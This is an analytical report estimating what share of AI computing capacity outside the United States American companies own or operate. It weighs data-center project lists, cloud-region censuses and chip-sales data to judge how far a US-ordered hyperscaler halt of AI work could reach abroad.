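# How much of the world's frontier-scale AI computing capacity outside the United States is owned or operated by American companies

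## What counts as American-owned computing capacity abroad

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on large clusters of specialised chips in data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China had 14 percent. Roughly a quarter of the total is outside the United States, a little over half of it in China. American companies own or run part of this foreign capacity. Nobody has published a direct measurement of that part, and the available estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of "own" and "run".

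The answer matters to anyone who proposes to stop AI development through a few American companies. The idea is attractive because ownership of the hardware is so concentrated. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research organization Epoch AI, most of the world's AI capacity belongs to the hyperscalers (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies that supply computing power could help enforce AI rules by restricting access for customers who break them. The most drastic version would be a hyperscaler-based halt, in which the US government orders the hyperscalers to stop AI training or use on all their capacity, at home and abroad.

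Such a halt would miss foreign capacity that no hyperscaler owns or operates. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign capacity is a quarter of the world total. If the hyperscalers could switch off half of it, an eighth of the world's capacity would keep running abroad, which is enough for a leading AI developer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using about that share at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of operational supply according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the hyperscalers could switch off nine-tenths of foreign capacity, only a fortieth of the world's capacity would remain, which probably would not be enough.

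### Five roles at one site

A hypothetical 200-megawatt data center in Norway would be about as large as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was in December 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Abilene site then ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. Five companies might have a part in the Norwegian data center, including a neocloud, a smaller and newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.

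| Role | Company in the example | What it could do to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the land and building | Norwegian property company | Cut the power or bar entry, if the lease allows it |
| Owner of the chips | British neocloud | Withdraw the chips, if the rental contract allows it |
| Operator | American data center company, not a hyperscaler | Switch off machines and lock out users |
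| Tenant | American hyperscaler | End its own jobs and close its customers' accounts |
| Developer of the model | French AI company, a customer of the hyperscaler | Stop the training run or withdraw the model |

This site counts as American if classified by its operator or tenant, but as foreign if classified by its developer or by who owns the building or the chips.

Published counts use different criteria. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them, so it would attribute the whole site to the British neocloud. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies sites by operator, defined as a company that either runs the data center or provides cloud services from it. By that rule the site is American. The paper's headline figure is that US companies operate 48 percent of a sample of non-US data center projects, weighted by investment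 value. This figure does not measure who owns the chips.

American policy is not uniform either. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. This rule depends on who uses the site, so a Chinese tenant would bring the Norwegian site under it even if the site's owners stayed the same.

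The gap between the computing capacity a company owns and the capacity it uses is widest for the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. Hyperscalers such as Meta and Microsoft also rent capacity. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. The user can also change while the owner stays the same. In 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic.

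The term "owner" is itself imprecise. Outside investors may hold part of a site through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold one asset), as Epoch AI expects with Meta's Hyperion data center. Epoch AI bases its figures on practical control rather than a strict legal or financial test. That is a sensible choice for a halt, though the operator often has practical control. For instance, when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control over the chips.

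### How an order would reach a foreign site

ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) lists five grounds on which international law allows a state to regulate conduct, and two matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, which gives Norway a claim over everything at the Norwegian site. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act, which gives the United States a claim over the American operator and the American tenant. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the field, accepts both grounds, subject to limits. Richardson and colleagues call an operator of this kind a "jurisdictional hook" and stress that a claim does not by itself give a government control. Several governments may have valid claims to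 one site, and which prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. American officials cannot enter a Norwegian data center without Norway's consent, so the US government has to act through the company.

It would pass in three steps, beginning with an order to the parent company in the United States. The legal authority for that order is weak. An executive order of June 2026 does not supply it, since the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing AI models. Bills for a mandatory pause exist in both houses of Congress (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), but *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that neither had received a hearing or a vote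 by November 2026. A company might comply without contesting the order, but if it refused, the government would probably have to go to court. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reached that conclusion about data centers inside the United States, finding that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and the US government has no control over the power supply to data centers abroad.

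Next, the parent has to get its subsidiary to act. A hyperscaler commonly holds a foreign site through a local company, which signs the leases and employs the staff. The parent can instruct that company's directors and, if it holds a majority of the shares, can usually replace them. The nearest legal precedent concerns data. American courts require companies to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", and *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* describes how they routinely apply this to a parent that keeps legal authority, technical access or operational leverage over data its foreign affiliates hold. Global Data Review (2019) points out that the test varies between courts, and it may depend on either a legal right or a practical ability to obtain the data. The analogy is imperfect because closing a site is a much bigger step than copying a file for a prosecutor.

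An American parent's instruction to its foreign subsidiary fails if local law forbids the subsidiary to obey. Under the usual international view, a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated in Norway is Norwegian whoever owns its shares. The United States ran into this problem with the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, which barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba. Other governments took legal countermeasures that weakened the law and left the subsidiaries subject to conflicting rules. American control is weaker still in a joint venture where the American company holds a minority stake, because it may be unable to give the instruction at all.

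A hyperscaler that runs its own cloud software at a site can ordinarily close accounts, cancel jobs and withhold updates from its headquarters, and it can tell its staff to switch machines off. It could probably target these measures fairly accurately. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could develop ways to use billing records and basic technical data they already have to recognise the training of a frontier model and measure the computing power it consumes. Without access to a customer's code, providers could not see which training data or safety tests the customer used.

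Physical possession could defeat the technical step. If the host government or the local staff refused to cooperate, they could disconnect the site from the parent's network, install other software and restart the chips, which can run without their owner's permission. That would take skill and time, and the site would lose updates, spare parts and support. American companies have cut off foreign customers under sanctions, and host states have seized foreign property, so ownership may not equal control in a crisis.

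A halt could also lose its reach gradually. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to places with laxer rules unless many countries adopt this kind of oversight together. A second halt, or one that Washington announced well in advance, would probably cover less computing capacity than a first, unexpected one.

### Three sets of American capacity

The phrase "American capacity abroad" can refer to any of three sets, each of which contains the one before it.

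The narrowest definition counts only capacity that hyperscalers own. An order to halt computing is most likely to work here, because the company that receives it usually also runs the machines. The next definition adds capacity that hyperscalers operate or rent but do not own, such as the Norwegian site. If the hyperscaler ended its jobs there, the training run would stop, but the British neocloud that owns the chips could look for another customer. Rented capacity stays halted only while the owner leaves the chips idle or the contract keeps other customers out.

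The broadest definition counts capacity controlled by any American company, including neoclouds such as CoreWeave and data center companies such as Equinix. Richardson and colleagues used a broad operator list of this kind, which includes Equinix, IBM and Dell as well as Amazon and Microsoft. Their figure can therefore overstate how much capacity the US government could reach through orders to the five hyperscalers alone. The government could also send orders to the smaller companies, since the nationality principle covers them equally, but the scheme would lose some of the simplicity that made it appealing.

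The capacity that American companies own or operate abroad may also shrink. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that on November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened American companies that build AI data centers abroad with "a tremendous tax", but gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* adds that only Congress can impose a tax. If such a policy took effect and companies of other nationalities built the sites instead, a halt would cover a smaller share of foreign capacity.

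### What each unit distorts

Estimates of capacity come in megawatts, in H100-equivalents or in dollars, and converting between them takes assumptions.

Megawatts, which measure electric power, are the easiest figure to find, because companies announce them and utilities have to supply the power. The figures are not always comparable, because some cover the whole site and others only the chips. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a whole AI data center at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a count in megawatts overstates the relative computing capacity of owners with older chips. OpenAI's power use rose nine or ten times, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeen times.

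H100-equivalents correct for this. They are calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations to those of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's average at the end of 2025 works out at about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so the Norwegian site's 200 megawatts would come to about 180,000. With OpenAI's mix of chips from two years earlier, the site would have only about 100,000.

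The H100-equivalent measures only peak performance. It ignores memory, the network between the chips and how well the software uses them, and it may overstate the performance of chips with strong specifications. Many of the underlying counts also come from sales, and chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation lags by one quarter, and 12 million if it lags by two.

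When nobody discloses chips or power, spending is the remaining measure of capacity. It is a better proxy than it might seem because IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of capital spending on current data centers and costs much the same everywhere, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar weights ignore bulk discounts and differences in local building costs. The date of the spending probably matters more. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a dollar in 2024 bought nearly three times the computing power of a dollar in 2020. Announced spending also includes unbuilt projects.

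### A moving threshold for frontier scale

A site is frontier-scale if it is large enough to train a model near the current best, and the size required keeps rising. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues described a 100-megawatt AI data center as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". A 200-megawatt site would have equaled all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 but only about a tenth of it two years later, by which time individual sites had exceeded 200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times the estimate for the Norwegian site.

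The American share of all foreign capacity may therefore differ from the American share of foreign frontier-scale capacity. A country could have substantial computing power spread across thirty sites and still be unable to train a leading model, unless its engineers could make distant sites work as one. Smaller sites can still pose a risk, because running a finished model takes far less concentrated hardware than training one, and ordinary sites can become capable of training runs that were once at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. In proportion, the Norwegian site could carry out at least four. Many small foreign sites can be left out of the count if a halt is meant only to stop the next frontier model, but nearly all of them must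 be included if it is meant to stop people from using a model that already exists.

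## Estimates from counts of data center projects and cloud regions

Two groups of researchers have counted sites around the world and looked up who runs them. Richardson and colleagues collected data center projects outside the United States from news reports, government announcements and industry reports. A group based mainly at the University of Oxford counted cloud regions, the locations a cloud company's customers can choose from. Most companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so Richardson and colleagues used each project's cost to approximate its computing power, while the Oxford group counted large and small regions equally.

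### A list of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for "sovereign compute projects" in the second and third quarters of 2024 and found 775 in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about each country, giving data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. When the tool returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They reviewed every entry themselves and took nothing directly from the AI-written summaries. A project could be finished or only planned, and one entry could cover a single building or a campus with several. Existing and planned investment in the dataset totaled $360 billion.

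To identify operators, Richardson and colleagues started with 26 well-known companies, ten of them American, and treated each as an operator by default. They then checked these cases individually and removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. The table follows the appendix to their 2025 preprint.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
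|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (in any country) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Company or body from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The third row is a subset of the second. A project counts as an "AI project" if the original news report or announcement linked it to AI, so it may not contain AI chips.

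American companies operate relatively few of the projects, but theirs are much larger on average. The shares imply that they operate about 140 projects costing roughly $1.2 billion each, compared with $0.3 billion each for the other 635. These averages are rough because many projects have no cost figure and are counted as zero.

American operators are also spread more widely than Chinese ones. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, while in eight it was all Chinese. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. A halt ordered by the US government would therefore affect some countries far more than others. The researchers also found large investments in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

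### The missing operators

The 48 percent figure is a minimum for this dataset because it assumes that none of the unidentified operators is American. If all of them were, the American share would be 84 percent. Leaving out the unassigned value gives 75 percent, which Richardson and colleagues also report. This assumes that the unidentified operators have the same mix of nationalities as the identified ones. For AI projects alone, the minimum is 56 percent, the maximum is 81 percent, and the share without the unassigned value is again 75 percent.

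Which of these is most plausible depends on why the operators are missing. Richardson and colleagues suggest that many of the projects were still being planned and had not announced an operator, in which case 48 percent could be well below the true share. But American companies probably account for a smaller share of the unidentified group than of the identified one, because a news report about a new data center is unlikely to leave out Microsoft or Amazon and may well leave out a local telecoms company or a ministry's IT department. If American companies account for a quarter of the unassigned value, their share of the total is 57 percent, and if they account for half, it is 66 percent.

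Richardson and colleagues recorded every company with any role in a project, whether as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier. American companies had a role in projects that made up 68 percent of total value. For the American share to be 84 percent, American companies would have to become the operators of many projects in which none yet had a recorded role. This is possible for planned sites, but it seems unlikely on that scale.

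The difference between having a role and running the site is wider among AI projects, where American companies had a role in 93 percent of the value but were the identified operators of only 56 percent. Hardware probably explains much of the difference, since every AI project with information on its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) used American designs. The United States can use export controls to influence the future supply of those chips, but an order to a cloud company would not apply to a site where the only American contribution was the hardware.

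### How the sample was drawn together

The wording of the search prompt probably lowers the American share. A search for sovereign compute projects will tend to find state-backed sites rather than ordinary commercial ones, such as an Amazon or Google data center in Ireland that serves customers across Europe. The dataset contains similar numbers of private projects, public projects and public-private partnerships, which is a lot of state involvement for a largely commercial industry. But the prompt also asked about partnerships with large companies, and these are often American. The researchers also began with one query per country, regardless of its size, so they may have missed more sites in large markets than in small ones.

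The headline figures from Richardson and colleagues combine finished and planned sites, so the American share of what was running in 2024 could be higher or lower than 48 percent. Some planned sites will never open, and others will open later or smaller than announced. The researchers found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, for 12 percent of projects. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in both the Netherlands and France. The data also predate the largest projects in the Gulf.

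The dataset's most important limitation is its thin coverage of China. Chinese companies' projects inside China make up only about 4 percent of the dataset's value, or about $14 billion, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China has more than half of all AI capacity outside the United States. The 48 percent figure is therefore closer to an estimate for the world outside both the United States and China than to one for all foreign capacity.

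As a rough correction, suppose that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI capacity, China 14 percent and everyone else 11 percent. If American companies operate none of the capacity in China and 56 percent of the capacity in the third group, the share that Richardson and colleagues found for AI projects, then their capacity abroad is about 6 percent of the world total, or about a quarter of all capacity outside the United States.

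The starting list of American operators includes companies other than the hyperscalers, which tends to make the 48 percent too high as an estimate of the hyperscalers' share alone. Equinix mainly rents space, power and network connections to tenants who bring their own machines. It could cut the power but usually cannot cancel a particular computing job. Dell is better known for selling servers, though the manual check should have removed projects in which it did only that. The list also includes the software company VMware, and Raxio, which builds data centers in Africa. Richardson and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of value by company, but the American companies that appear most often in their data are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so the smaller companies may add only a little to the 48 percent. Meta, the fifth hyperscaler, is not on the starting list.

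Cost is a workable proxy for computing power only for projects whose cost has been published. Foreign operators from countries other than the United States and China ran 12 percent of projects, or about 93, yet their share of the value rounds to zero. Taken literally, that means their projects were worth less than $1.8 billion in total, or under $20 million each. Some may be small facilities, but missing cost figures seem a likelier explanation, since the starting list for this group includes the French companies Orange and OVH. If American companies publish their spending more often than others do, weighting projects by cost exaggerates the American share. Richardson and colleagues also did not adjust costs for inflation or for the improvement in chips between 2020 and 2024, the years that their data cover best.

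These biases do not cancel exactly. The dataset fits reasonably well with an American share of between one-half and two-thirds of capacity outside the United States and China. If China's capacity is counted in full, the share falls to perhaps a quarter or a little more.

### From the foreign share to a world share

Richardson and colleagues went on to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim jurisdiction over, either because it stands on American soil or because an American company operates it. They took the first part from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, which estimated in 2025 that the United States had 54 percent of capacity. They then applied their own figure of 48 percent to the remaining 46 percent:

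0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

With the 56 percent for AI projects, the result is 80 percent:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.56 = 0.80

Synergy's figure is a poor fit for this calculation. According to its publication's title, it covers hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, while the 775 projects also include supercomputers and small government facilities. More importantly, the figure is not specific to AI. Storing email and serving web pages use a lot of data center capacity but few AI chips, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than ordinary servers are. The table shows how the world figure changes with the inputs. The first two rows are the researchers' own results, and the others use the shares of AI capacity given above.

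| Inputs | Capacity in the United States | American-operated share of the rest | World share within American jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 54% | 48% | 76% |
| AI projects, with Synergy's general figure | 54% | 56% | 80% |
| AI projects, with a figure for AI capacity | 75% | 56% | 89% |
| The same, with China at its full weight | 75% | 25% | 81% |

The last row nearly matches the researchers' 80 percent for AI by coincidence, because two errors of about equal size offset each other. Synergy's general figure understates how much AI capacity is in the United States, and the shortage of Chinese projects leads to an overestimate of how much of the rest American companies operate.

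The world figure is also a poor guide to the American share abroad. In the last two rows, the American share of foreign capacity falls from 56 to 25 percent, while the world figure falls by only eight points. On these numbers, Washington might have a claim over 80 percent of the world's computing capacity but only a quarter of the capacity abroad.

### Two censuses of cloud regions

A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centers in one area, usually named after a nearby city. Customers have to choose a region when they rent computing power, so providers publish their regions and the types of chip available in each. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by the Oxford group of Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, uses this information instead of news reports to list every region that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023. The group checked each region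 for five types of Nvidia chip. The oldest was the V100, from 2017, and the most powerful was the H100, which had just been released.

That first census does not measure ownership directly, because the researchers published their counts by host country and left the nationality of providers to later work. They examined it in a second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), which distinguishes three things a government might mean by having its own AI computing power: the data centers are on its territory, its own companies own them, or its own companies supply the chips. The second census covered nine providers with about 70 percent of the global market. The three added since the first census were the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

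| | First census (October 2023) | Second census (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 3 American, 3 Chinese | 3 American, 3 Chinese, 3 European |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| of which in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| of which in China | 27 | 22 |
| of which elsewhere | 52 | 84 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 (some accounts differ) |

Accounts of the second census give different numbers of host countries, though this does not affect the ownership figures. ITPro and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* give 33, which ITPro divides into 24 countries with chips suited to training and nine with chips suited only to running finished models. Deloitte gives 34, and TechRepublic's *Global Divide* gives 32. Counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China, as the first census did, might account for a difference of one.

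The choice of which chips to count can matter more. In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with AI chips, and all four regions offered only the V100. Brazil was the only South American country still listed in the second census. The providers may have withdrawn their oldest chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them, and either change could remove a country from the list even if it lost no data centers.

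The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports the nationality of the providers in the second census. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Even if American companies ran all 26 of the regions in the United States, they also ran 61 of the 106 elsewhere, so their share abroad was at least 58 percent. If Chinese companies ran all 22 regions in China, the American share of the 84 regions outside both countries was at least 73 percent.

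The second figure is close to the 75 percent that Richardson and colleagues obtained by dropping projects with no identified operator. This agreement is weak evidence, because both methods find large cloud companies more easily than small ones. The Oxford group chose its nine providers in advance, and six of them were the American and Chinese market leaders. The nine did not include neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, or most national telecoms companies. The census also omits the American companies Oracle and Meta.

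The providers in the census also do not always own the data centers they use. Hawkins and colleagues describe their second level as the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, but a cloud company can offer a region from a leased building. The census shows who sells the service there, which may be more useful for a halt because the seller can usually close the accounts.

### Why regions say little about size

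Neither census counted the chips in each region. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscale cloud providers, and none was willing or able to give a figure. The interviewees agreed that the number varies widely between regions. Some regions have so few AI chips that only a handful of customers can use them at once, and American regions probably have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

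Region counts can therefore badly misrepresent computing capacity. In the first census, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, and in the second, the European Union had 27 and the United States had 26. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together have less computing power than Amazon's Project Rainier campus. The second census also underweights China, which had only about a fifth of the foreign regions, far below its share of foreign AI capacity.

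Of the 79 regions outside the United States that had AI chips in October 2023, only one, in the Netherlands, offered the H100. Thirty offered the A100, the previous model, and nine of those were in China. This suggests very little of the cloud capacity abroad was then suitable for training a frontier model. The data are now three years old and exclude Google's own AI chips, which the researchers left out for practical reasons.

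Counts of cloud regions have been mistaken for measures of computing power. Deloitte cites the Oxford research for the claim that American and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of all AI computing power, and predicts that everyone else's share will probably double from 10 percent by 2030. The Oxford censuses did not measure computing power, so these shares cannbe calculated from them. American and Chinese providers accounted for 126 of the 132 cloud regions counted, or 95 percent, but even that figure depends heavily on which nine providers the researchers chose.

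The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted the same method for its own statistics. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* says the method's main limitation is that it does not give quantities. *AI compute* describes the OECD's newer data, which are collected automatically and use smaller units called availability zones, several of which can make up one region. Zones show more precisely what is available where, but each can still contain one data center or several.

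Both censuses cover only public clouds, so they also leave out government supercomputers and, more importantly, private clusters, which companies build for their own use or rent out whole to another company. Private clusters can be very large. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2024 that the company was investing in 340,000 of Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, none of which would appear in a census of cloud regions. If a company later needs fewer of its chips and opens such a cluster to outside customers, the census might show a new region even though the chips had been running for years.

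## Estimates from chip sales and customs records

Epoch AI estimates AI capacity from the number of chips the main designers have sold. A count of sites would leave out how many chips each one holds. Epoch has two datasets that divide up the world's AI capacity, one by the company that owns the chips and the other by the country where they ended up. Neither dataset gives both the owner and the location of the same chip, so readers have to infer the American share of foreign capacity from the two together.

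### From sales to owners

The ownership figures are based on a count of chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a dataset of AI chip shipments and their total computing capacity. The dataset covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which according to Epoch AI supply the large majority of the world's AI capacity. The estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three, and draw mainly on the companies' reported revenue and on analyst and press reports about chip prices.

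Some of these chips are easy to assign to owners. Until the end of 2025, Google kept all its TPU chips and rented them out through its cloud, and Amazon did the same with its Trainium chips. Huawei's chips are assigned to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers. They also matter most, because Nvidia supplies over 66 percent of the world's AI capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

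Nvidia rarely names its buyers, but it regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI uses outside analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

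| Company | Estimated share of Nvidia's data center revenue, through 2024 | The same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' figures mostly stop in early 2025, so the last column depends on Epoch AI's own adjustments. In a typical adjustment, Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 percent to about 13 percent. If the share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which is hard to believe because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers.

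Hyperscalers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10 percent discount, that is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent to account for this.

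The evidence for AMD is thinner and comes largely from a single Omdia estimate that Meta and Microsoft together bought about 80 percent of AMD's main AI chip in 2024. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers bought that large a share, and puts Meta's share in 2025 at between 30 and 60 percent.

To handle such ranges, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing different values for the uncertain inputs. It reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

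Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nvidia chips account for about 40 of the 71 percentage points and Google's TPUs for about 20, with the rest mainly Amazon's own chips and AMD's. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

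These estimates don't show where the chips are, so they don't distinguish a Microsoft chip in Ireland from one in Iowa. Epoch AI says that location was outside the project's scope as of early 2026, and that American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad.

### From customs records to countries

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a chip bound for a data center in almost any other country must cross a border, where customs officers record it. Huawei's chips are the main exception, because Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain and sells mostly inside China.

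Epoch AI's import explorer, launched on October 27, 2026, uses this to estimate each country's share, combining customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists an update to the database on November 12, gives the same two figures. They imply that 28 percent of the world's capacity is outside the United States, with a little over a third of that in China and the rest, about 18 percent of the world total, in other countries.

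Customs records are also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because a declaration gives the value of a shipment, not the number of operations its chips can perform. Chips also pass through countries where other companies build them into servers. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data center revenue from those customers was for end users in the United States and Europe. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

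The import explorer replaces an older method of estimating location, listing the world's known AI supercomputers one by one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents such a list, which Epoch AI maintains. As of May 2025, about 75 percent of the listed performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The very similar estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues probably comes from the same data, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

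A list like this can include only reported clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch AI's cluster data, describes the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smaller sites in other countries are probably easy to miss too. In the list, only 10 percent of capacity is outside the United States and China, compared with 18 percent in the import data, and that difference greatly affects the estimate of the American share abroad.

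The list records both the owner and the country of each cluster, so in principle a researcher could use it to measure American ownership abroad directly. But the result would cover only clusters that their owners had publicised or whose existence had leaked.

### Combining the two

The two datasets can still give an estimate of how much capacity the hyperscalers own abroad. The arithmetic is not Epoch AI's, and it joins figures with different methods and dates. It uses three quantities, each a percentage of the world's AI capacity:

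- *H* is the hyperscalers' share, 71.
- *U* is the share located in the United States, 72.
- *N* is the share located in the United States but not owned by hyperscalers, which is unknown.

Inside the United States, the hyperscalers own whatever the other owners do not, or *U* − *N*. The rest of their capacity must be abroad:

*H* − (*U* − *N*) = 71 − (72 − *N*) = *N* − 1

The hyperscalers' foreign capacity rises with the amount that other companies own in the United States because *H* and *U* are fixed. If other companies own more of the chips in the United States, more of the hyperscalers' chips must be abroad.

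| *N* | Hyperscaler capacity abroad, share of world total | Share of all foreign capacity | Share of capacity outside both the United States and China | Part of the hyperscalers' own capacity that is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | 25% | 39% | 10% |
| 12% | 11% | 39% | 61% | 15% |
| 16% | 15% | 54% | 83% | 21% |

The fourth column assumes that the hyperscalers own no AI chips in China. All the figures refer to chips that the hyperscalers own, which is the narrowest of the three definitions of American capacity.

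The table's range is too wide to be of much use, because a halt that reached 83 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China would be a very different policy from one that reached 39 percent. The result depends on *N*, and there is some evidence for both higher and lower values.

### Other owners in the United States

CoreWeave is the largest American owner outside the five. It discloses more than most companies because it is publicly traded and its business is almost entirely renting out AI chips. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. A year later it reported 850 megawatts but gave no chip count, so Epoch AI estimated one by dividing the new power among the chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. It assumed about 1,500 watts for each H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and 2,100 to 2,300 watts for newer models. With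 an allowance for chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, the estimate is about 852,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

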